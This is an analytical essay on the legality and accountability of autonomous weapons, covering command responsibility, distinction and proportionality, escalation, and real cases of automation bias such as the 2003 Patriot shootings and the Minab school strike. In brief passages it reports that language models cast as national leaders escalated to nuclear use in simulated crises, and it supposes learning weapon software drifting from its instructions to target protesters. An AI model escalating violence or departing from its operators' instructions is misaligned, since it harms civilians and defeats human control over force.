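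Schmitt answers the accountability argument by saying that commanders remain responsible for how they use a weapon. In a passage quoted by Heller, Schmitt writes that commanders are responsible for a war crime if they should have known that someone had programmed a weapon to commit it and did nothing to stop its use. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect a commander's decision to launch to be reasonable. On this view, a commander who sends out a drone without asking how it treats people who surrender is at fault whatever the drone then does.

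A person can be at fault for an unlawful killing without having committed a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, quotes the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which separates recklessness from negligence. The commentary treats failing to seek precise information as negligence, punishable at least by disciplinary measures. National law can go further. US military law, for example, makes it a crime to cause an unlawful death through culpable negligence.

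Human Rights Watch also fears that a weapon could kill unlawfully several times before any commander had a duty to stop it. It asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should, because drones that run the same software share its faults, while soldiers in the same unit differ in character. But commanders get this warning only if somebody finds out what happened, and a drone that destroys itself without sending back pictures leaves no record that a soldier it killed had raised his hands to surrender.

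### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who deliberately designed a drone's software to attack people with their hands raised would be guilty of a war crime. Concealing a known fault is a harder case. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The military officer who launched it did not know about the fault, but the programmer who tested the software did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

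Charging the programmer as an accomplice has a weakness, because an accomplice must assist someone else's crime and the officer has committed none. The ICC's statute also covers people who commit a crime through an innocent person. That provision fits better, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer intended the deaths or knew they would follow. A programmer who forgot to train the software on images of surrendering soldiers would not be guilty of a war crime.

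The ICC tries only human beings, so a company that made the weapon would face at most a civil suit for compensation. US law is unusually friendly to people who sue, but Human Rights Watch examined it and still expected such suits to fail. A military manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. US courts also dismiss claims that arise from combat.

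Without immunity, the dead soldier's family would still have to prove that the drone was defective. Human Rights Watch considers this difficult because the law of war permits some civilian deaths, so a death does not prove a malfunction. This is less of a problem here, since the law does not permit an attack on a soldier who has visibly surrendered. Gary Brown, a former senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues in a 2016 article, also called *Out of the Loop*, that manufacturers would be as liable as makers of bombs and bullets, which he admits in a footnote means "not very liable".

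### The state

The army's own state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. The dead soldier's government would have to prove that this army launched the drone and that the killing broke the law, but it would not have to find a guilty individual. Human Rights Watch concedes that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy.

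The state could still deny that it broke the law by arguing that nobody could have been expected to recognise the surrender, because nobody was watching. If a court accepted this, armies could escape their duties by using weapons that detect less. On a better reading of the law, the question is whether the attacker would have recognised the surrender after taking all feasible precautions, including in its choice of weapon.

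Enforcement is a greater problem. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. By Crootof's count in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault.

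### The comparison with human soldiers

Heller argues that a gap in responsibility counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. An infantryman who shoots a surrendering enemy because he mistakes a raised hand for a grenade throw has committed no war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Soldiers who murder prisoners may also escape punishment, because their comrades keep quiet or their own army does not want a trial.

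Human Rights Watch can answer that a court could at least convict a human murderer, but using machines may reduce the number of murders. Suppose human troops unlawfully kill ten surrendering soldiers, four of them deliberately, and a court convicts the killer in one case. Suppose also that autonomous drones in the same battle would have killed five, all by error, with no convictions. Using drones would raise the share of these killings that go unpunished from 90 to 100 percent, but the number of unpunished killings would fall from nine to five.

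Anyone who values punishment mainly as a deterrent should prefer the drones in this example. Sparrow might not, because he thinks respect for the dead requires that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. The numbers are invented, and drones that were bad at recognising surrender could kill fifty people. Heller's comparison therefore makes the accountability argument depend largely on how often the weapons make mistakes.

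### Responsibility without a guilty mind

Several writers would assign responsibility without looking for one guilty person. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that members of the military chain of command can share it. Brown similarly points to the people who write the rules of engagement. This describes armies well, since different officers buy a weapon, approve its use and choose its targets. But if each of them was only slightly careless, their combined carelessness does not give any of them a guilty mind.

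Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that an officer could accept responsibility in advance in exchange for a prestigious post. This reduces the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the officer has agreed to bear blame for events beyond anyone's control. The agreement could justify dismissing or demoting the officer, but not a prison sentence, because a court needs proof of what the accused did and knew, and the agreement does not provide it.

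Crootof proposes a category of "war torts" for which states would be responsible. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Under her scheme, a state would have to pay whenever its autonomous weapon seriously violated the law of war, and the victim would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. She compares this to the rules for other activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. Having to pay for every such violation would give the state a reason to improve its weapons and use them less often. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue for victims.

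Crootof prefers this to making negligence a war crime. Accidents are so common in war, she argues, that every commander would become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force. She overstates the danger, since a court could require gross negligence. Under the ICC's statute, military commanders can already be convicted if they "should have known" of their subordinates' crimes. But she is right that a prison sentence for an unforeseeable malfunction would be unjust.

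Human Rights Watch objects to compensation without fault because it doesn't condemn the wrongdoer, does little to deter the next one, and would be acceptable to few governments. The deterrence objection is weaker, because large payments can change what an army buys, though a rich state might still treat them as a routine expense. Governments do sometimes pay voluntarily. Crootof cites a count of about $32 million that the United States gave to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

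Crootof's 2016 scheme still requires a serious violation. If nobody could have recognised the soldier's surrender, his killing may not have been one, and his family would then receive nothing. Her 2022 article with the same title addresses lawful but unintended harm, for which nobody is now liable. But that article is about harm to civilians, so the soldier's family might still receive nothing.

### A ban, a human decision or rules on command

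The accountability gap is too narrow to justify, by itself, the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch recommends. A court could convict people who knew that a drone would kill soldiers who had surrendered, national law could punish carelessness, and the state would owe compensation for a breach. The remaining cases are failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and ordinary missiles can also fail this way. Software that keeps learning after launch would widen the gap, which is a reason to restrict such software.

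O'Connell's near-time decision would help if the operator could see the target. An operator who watched the soldier raise his hands and let the drone continue would have the guilty mind that a court requires, but one who approved the strike from a blurred image seconds before impact would not. Crootof observes that a well-tested weapon may still cause a serious violation after a person makes an informed decision to use it, with nobody guilty of a crime. The crew of the *Vincennes* decided to fire very shortly before the killing, and the US Navy publicly punished no one.

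Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that a pilot is fully responsible for attacking an aircraft that a computer has wrongly labelled as hostile. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, is more hopeful. He rejects split responsibility and an extension of command responsibility as unworkable, and concludes that a human must be responsible for selecting the target and deciding to attack. Brown calls it a "thin justification" to keep a person involved only to have someone to blame. That criticism is fair when the person cannot see enough to prevent the death. When they can, preventing it is a much better reason for the requirement than having someone to prosecute.

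Clearer rules on command would close more of the gap in responsibility. An army could name the officer who authorises each mission, tell that officer how often the weapon failed to recognise surrender in tests, and store the sensor data. After an unexplained killing, it could ground every drone with the same software. States could punish officers who neglected these duties even if nobody had died, so prosecutors would not have to prove what an officer knew about a particular soldier. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has also drafted clauses on responsibility. Strict rules of this kind would almost prohibit drones that hunt soldiers and send back no data, because commanders could not find out whom the drones had killed.

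## Whether machines can obey the law of war

How much the accountability gap matters depends on how often autonomous weapons would kill people the law protects. Writers on both sides usually discuss this by asking whether a machine can obey the law of war. That wording confuses whether the machine must make legal judgements itself with whether a person can lawfully use it in a particular place for a particular purpose.

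### Who has to make the legal judgement

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect only a running adult and two armed people. The example assumes that the robot must do everything the soldier does. A navy may fire a torpedo at a submarine even though the torpedo cannot tell a game from an attack, because there are no children there to mistake for attackers.

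The ICRC wants new bans and Heller opposes them, but both treat the decision to attack as one that people make. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) therefore more usefully ask, in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, how far the law lets people rely on autonomous functions when making targeting judgements. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

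A commander has to settle before launch whatever an autonomous weapon cannot determine afterwards. Over an empty stretch of sea, the weapon may only have to recognise a missile. In a town, the commander cannot know who will be in the street when the weapon strikes, and so may use it there only if it can tell protected people from lawful targets at that moment.

For that advance judgement, the ICRC requires the commander to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, so lawful strikes cannot offset an unlawful one. No weapon could meet this standard if it were read literally, because every sensor makes errors. The ICRC makes the standard more workable by asking commanders to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable".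 The law judges human attackers in a similar way, and it sets no permitted error rate for humans or weapons.

### Distinction

Whatever sets the weapon off must still be a lawful target at that moment. This is easiest to ensure when the target looks and sounds unlike anything civilian. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A weapon designed to attack the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same model carrying families away from the fighting. Using it where such traffic is foreseeable would be an indiscriminate attack, even if using it on an empty road would be lawful.

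Heller argues that identifying which people may lawfully be attacked is simpler than critics think. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever the soldier is thinking, so a weapon needs only to recognise the uniform. Surrender also depends on outward signs, such as raised hands, a white flag or, for an aircrew, waggling the aircraft's wings. A civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection from attack, whatever the motive.

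The ICRC replies that these signs have no fixed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The wounded are even harder to recognise, because a man lying motionless may be unconscious or taking aim. Heller is right that the weapon need not read minds, but his list of signals does not help a soldier too badly hurt to give one. The ICRC thinks an army that sent a swarm of drones unable to recognise such people might also break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

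Heller concedes that a human would be better than a machine at recognising the children's game if the toys looked real and the mother did not shout anything clear. But he then replaces the soldier in the story with a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and who might well shoot the children. Autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers like this as well as with rested ones.

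### How false alarms add up

Suppose 20 fighters are hiding in a district with 2,000 civilians, and a drone's software wrongly flags 1 civilian in 100 as a fighter. If it also recognises every fighter, it flags 20 fighters and 20 civilians. Half the people it would attack are civilians, although it classifies 99 percent of civilians correctly. The general formula is:

civilian share of people flagged = (f × C) ÷ (f × C + h × F)

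Here C and F are the numbers of civilians and fighters, f is the share of civilians wrongly flagged, and h is the share of fighters correctly flagged. To cut the civilian share to 5 percent while still finding every fighter, the software could flag only about 1 civilian in 1,900. Developers would need about 5,700 independent trials on civilians with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, and the trial conditions would have to resemble those in the district where the army meant to use the drone.

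A drone also looks at people more than once. If each look carried an independent 1 percent risk of wrongly flagging a civilian, ten looks at everybody would flag about 190 civilians. In practice, errors tend to recur with the same people, so fewer civilians would be flagged in total, but some would face a higher risk. A farmer carrying a long-handled tool, for example, may be mistaken for a rifleman every time.

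Suppose a tank-recognition system with a 1 percent error rate searches open desert that contains 20 tanks and 5 civilian lorries. On average it will mistake 0.05 civilian vehicles for tanks, or about one in every 400 vehicles it flags. If 500 cars carrying refugees then cross the desert, the average rises to about five, and about one flagged vehicle in five is civilian. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test score alone cannot show that a weapon is lawful to use.

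The same arithmetic applies to a human who makes the same errors. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. But soldiers can often wait, call out or ask someone who knows the area before they shoot. A weapon that attacks on the first match makes no such check unless its designers build one in.

### Proportionality

Someone must compare the civilian harm expected from a strike with its military value. Software can help estimate the harm, because armed forces already have methods for calculating the likely damage around a target. The military value depends on the commander's plans and on events elsewhere, and even Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to be able to judge it in the foreseeable future.

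Heller answers that humans are no better at weighing a destroyed tank against a ruined water system. The comparison is difficult for anyone, but a commander can hear that the enemy is withdrawing and realize that destroying the tank now brings less military advantage. A drone without a radio link cannot receive that news. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, therefore made it a condition that the weapon constantly receive new information about military advantage, which it would also need to determine whether many objects are lawful targets. Armies want autonomous weapons because they can operate when radio links are jammed, but jamming also makes this condition hard to meet.

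Commanders may sometimes count the military value of several strikes together. If an army sends loitering munitions against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that each strike can be judged by its contribution to the whole assault. Unconnected strikes need separate justification.

Heller also expects greater accuracy to make proportionality easier. He gives the example of a tiny drone that kills one military leader with a few grams of explosive, with no expected harm to bystanders. The small charge does protect bystanders, but if the drone picks the wrong person, it still kills a civilian. A pilot could also fly the same drone, so the small charge is not an advantage of autonomy.

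### Precautions

Commanders may be unable to call off an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC does not accept the weapon's limitations as an excuse. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that lets someone stop the strike or warn civilians, it may have a duty to do so. The ICRC also says that a self-deactivation timer or a sophisticated fuse is not enough by itself. An army choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that an operator can switch off.

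Heller draws the opposite conclusion from the same rules. He argues that an army would have to send an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so could reduce civilian deaths. Both readings are sound, because the rules require armies to choose whichever feasible method spares more civilians.

Brehm wants people to keep active control over every attack, constantly or at frequent intervals, and to limit its area and duration so that they can notice changes and respond in time. A strict reading of this requirement would exclude most weapons that nobody can contact after launch, while the ordinary rule allows for cases where contact is not feasible.

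The table applies the three rules to the weapons described at the start.

| Weapon | Distinction | Proportionality | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Fails wherever civilians may walk | Nobody can estimate the harm years ahead | Fencing and monitoring help, but only while someone maintains them |
| Phalanx on a warship | Can meet it against missiles if the crew watches for other aircraft | Easy in open sea, harder in a harbour | Can meet it, because the crew can stop the gun |
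| Harpy | Can meet it where only military radars match the profile | Depends on what the crew knows about the radars' surroundings | Needs recent information and a short search |
| Bumblebee | Depends on whether the crew chose the right building | The crew can judge the surroundings before locking on | Can meet it if jamming leaves no better option and the final dive is short |
| Drone that searches for people | Fails in a town; at a trench it must also recognise surrender and wounds | Often easy with a small charge and isolated soldiers | Hard to meet with no video or link, especially if a piloted drone could do the job |

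### The case for machines without fear

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, argued early on that machines could behave better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he writes that a soldier who cannot tell whether a figure is armed may shoot first to stay alive, whereas a robot can wait because its commander can accept losing it. A robot also feels no anger after a comrade's death, and it need not make the human mistake of forcing new information to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. Arkin also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record the soldiers' crimes.

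Arkin supports this with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

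Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, writes that he has seen so many violations by humans in real conflicts that his first reaction to autonomous weapons is hope. He thinks it is more reasonable to expect an engineer in a peaceful workplace to follow the law than to expect a soldier under fire to do so. A robot could also delay using force until the last moment, when the target has been established as legitimate. Heller cites research that quick, intuitive judgements are more prone to bias than slow, deliberate ones, and adds that the people who program and activate a weapon usually have more time than those in battle.

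The engineer is calmer than the soldier but knows much less about the street where the weapon will strike. Every weapon that runs the software also repeats the engineer's mistakes. Waiting for more certainty can waste a small attack drone, which may have only a few minutes of battery left. Commanders short of drones would be tempted to lower the level of certainty required for an attack.

Using machines that feel no anger also does not prevent killings that an army intends. Heller cites a monitoring project that listed 20 conflicts in which armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Some soldiers refuse orders to kill civilians. A designer could program a weapon to refuse them too, but a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to buy it. The optimistic case is therefore strongest for armies that already try to obey the law.

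In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin was more cautious than many people who cite him. He thought machines could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He supported the call for a moratorium but opposed an outright ban as premature.

### Evidence from the field

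Much of this argument concerned machines that did not yet exist. Heller relied on figures such as the nearly 95 percent accuracy of a program that sorted photographs of consumer goods. In 2023 he thought giving a machine common sense would probably require general artificial intelligence, which he placed decades away. That view now looks too cautious, since the AI of 2026 interprets images, speech and unclear situations far better than those earlier systems. Predictions that no machine could ever understand a mother's shout are a weak basis for a permanent ban. But the best models run in data centres, while a small drone carries much less computing power and jamming can cut off its communications.

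There is still little public evidence on how well weapons recognise targets in combat. Ukrainian drones hit more often with lock-on guidance, but a pilot chooses the target, so the higher hit rates do not show whether software would have chosen correctly. The developer's account of the test near Bakhmut includes no count of people the drones wrongly attacked or spared. In the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia, the software may have worked as intended. If so, the fault was in the target profile, and better recognition would not have saved anyone.

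Mechanical reliability is also a problem. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to be less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies will hack them, feed them false signals and disguise targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes an older experiment in which marines tried to reach a robot without its software detecting them. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a tree, and all succeeded. Newer software would probably catch those tricks, but soldiers would invent others. The response to such tricks that would most endanger civilians would be to make the software less strict about what counts as a fighter.

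In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC observed that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons themselves, because people chose most of the targets in those wars and governments decided how much destruction to accept.

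### Software whose choices nobody can foresee

O'Connell regards learning software as a "black box" because even its programmers cannot trace how it reaches its results. They can try to work out the reasons afterwards from what it does, which for a weapon means from whom it has killed. She imagines a weapon programmed to attack members of Islamic State that later learns to attack protesters in Iran. The Iranian government also calls the protesters terrorists and has detained and tortured them, so the data about the two groups look alike.

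This is a powerful objection to a weapon that keeps learning after launch and can change its own targets. An army can avoid that danger by freezing the software before use, as O'Connell's critics would recommend. Testers can then measure how often the weapon makes mistakes, even if nobody can explain each one.

The ICRC compares using a weapon whose behaviour the user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing". It has the same concern about complex swarms, because drones that react to one another may behave in ways that none of them would alone. Users could predict the results only as probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could foresee the effects well enough. But probability alone cannot make a weapon unlawful, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. The difficulty with a swarm is that testers may never have seen the combination of drones, weather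 and enemy tricks that it meets in battle, and then they have no reliable probabilities to give the commander.

### Starting or widening a war

O'Connell separately argues that autonomous weapons could break the law on starting wars. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. An attack outside these exceptions would be unlawful even if it hit only soldiers. O'Connell thinks a weapon could launch such an attack because programmers had built a mistaken view of self-defence into it, or because its learning software had moved away from its instructions. She also fears that very fast weapons could make an existing conflict escalate uncontrollably.

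Suppose an autonomous armed drone guards a disputed coast in peacetime and fires on a foreign patrol boat that has strayed across the boundary. An automated weapon on a nearby foreign ship fires back, and the two countries are now in a battle that neither government ordered. A human crew could make the same mistake, but it would probably hail the boat first, and its superiors might have time to intervene.

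This danger depends heavily on where and when a state switches the weapon on. When two states are already at war, another strike on an enemy tank does not raise the question of who may start a war, though a strike on a neutral ship might. A rule against using autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, except to stop incoming munitions, would answer much of O'Connell's objection without banning them in war.

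*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which human players managed a crisis in East Asia with widespread autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game is an example of how this might happen, but a single game is not enough to estimate how often it would.

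In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had recent language models act as national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In nearly all of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The result is a reason not to let such models decide on war, but it is much less relevant to a drone that searches for tanks, which has no nuclear weapons and no strategy to choose.

Heller finds a different version of the objection most persuasive. Democracies hesitate to go to war partly because voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die. Experiments he cites found that support for military action also falls as the number of foreign civilian deaths rises. If autonomous weapons reduced both kinds of deaths, governments might fight more often. Heller still does not think this justifies a ban, because the same argument would apply to almost every weapon that protects soldiers or spares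 civilians, and a ban would force a country defending itself to risk more of its own people.

### Which objections better machines would answer

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to supply them for fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considered them too unreliable. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of Claude's military use, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, and that the safeguards they would need did not exist. But he accepted that the weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

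Amodei's objection would be much weaker if tests showed that the systems were reliable and the safeguards worked. The same is true of most complaints about mistaken identity, including failures to recognise surrender. O'Connell's objection about conscience and the argument from dignity would still apply to better machines.

Better recognition also cannot give a weapon information that its sensors cannot detect. Even a perfect camera cannot show that two governments agreed to a ceasefire ten minutes ago. The danger of accidental escalation may grow as machines improve, because faster weapons on both sides would leave governments less time to stop a fight that began by mistake.

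## What human approval adds in practice

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects nobody if that person approves whatever the machine proposes. Article 36 and Sharkey accept this, so they ask for information, time and attention as well as approval. Armies have supervised automated weapons for decades, and psychologists have begun to measure how people respond to a machine's advice on whom to attack.

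### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, blames both losses largely on the US Army's habit of trusting the system without question.

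On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from a mission when a US Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a dot approaching fast from 23,000 feet and had 60 seconds to decide what it was, according to a Times article in the AI Incident Database. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. A British board of inquiry found that the US Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

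Commanders then wanted to check each target again before firing, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. One battery was in automatic mode, so its launcher fired as soon as it was ready. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) records that the interceptor, with no missile to hit, struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This happened very shortly after a human order, although nobody had decided to kill anyone.

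An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there was enough information to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Patriot crews had to find very few real missiles among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriot might have had to counter, against 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms.

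Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. But the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. After the shootings, a general asked how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that a poorly trained crew in effect makes a weapon fully automatic. Officials had long required "positive human control" over such systems but, in his experience, considered "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement.

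People can also wrongly distrust a machine that is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Crootof's account, in which Aegis labelled the airliner a fighter, puts more blame on the machine. The US Navy's investigation supports Kahn and colleagues on the main point, because it found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it diving. Teaching crews to distrust their equipment would therefore not have prevented all of these deaths.

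### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used a program called Gospel to propose buildings as targets and another called Lavender to help identify suspected militants. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because people order the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said that early in the war the army let staff adopt its lists without thorough checks, although about 10 percent of a sample had been wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

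If both figures were right, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The interviews do not establish how many of them the army attacked.

The army denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike.

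Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the army's records. But even if the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer is right, an analyst who spends an hour on a file and then applies a low standard of certainty will still approve attacks on the wrong people.

### The Iran war

More is public about the American use of targeting software in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. According to Kahn and colleagues, senior commanders received information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. In an earlier trial, an Army unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

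The Washington Post reported in March that the software helped generate and rank targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* repeats that report and includes a statement by the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The Pentagon likewise told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and no public evidence contradicts this.

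American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so this average does not measure how long anybody spent on a particular target. At least one target did not get enough time. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials described its findings to Bloomberg, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises them.

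The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the database used for targeting still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The investigators also found that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for checking targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and there is no evidence that its software malfunctioned.

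People approved this strike, which would have satisfied a rule requiring only a human decision. The investigators' findings suggest that the approval failed because each side of the process relied on a check that the other was not making.

### Experiments on machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report an alarming result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their volunteers saw eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the volunteers could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

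When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their judgement in 58 percent of cases, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so in 67 percent. Accuracy in cases of disagreement fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, worse than guessing, in the second. It fell because, if a person is right 65 percent of the time, an adviser who contradicts that person at random is wrong 65 percent of the time.

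Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedures, and their volunteers were not soldiers. More importantly, the volunteers had nothing to check the robot's answers against. They could look at the last image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, and their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 percent. Deferring to a robot that seems competent is not foolish in that position. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people decide when they have time but no information than of how careless people decide.

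In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the identifying features were visible enough to check, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The AI's advice was correct in about half of those trials. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

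Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the comparison cannot prove it, because West Point selects its students and the cadets were already much better at the task in the practice rounds. The civilians also took part three years earlier, before most people had used AI chatbots. The cadets' response to information about the adviser's testing does suggest that training helps. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as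 when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference among the civilians.

Familiarity with an adviser does not remove its influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command post. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians in a hypothetical scenario. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive, so replacing the robot with a human adviser would not have made the cadets any firmer. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers kept asking.

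### What improves the check

To reduce excessive trust, Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the machine's recommendation. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures worked. But the volunteers in their own study had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still deferred to it. Thinking first probably helps only when people have evidence to consider.

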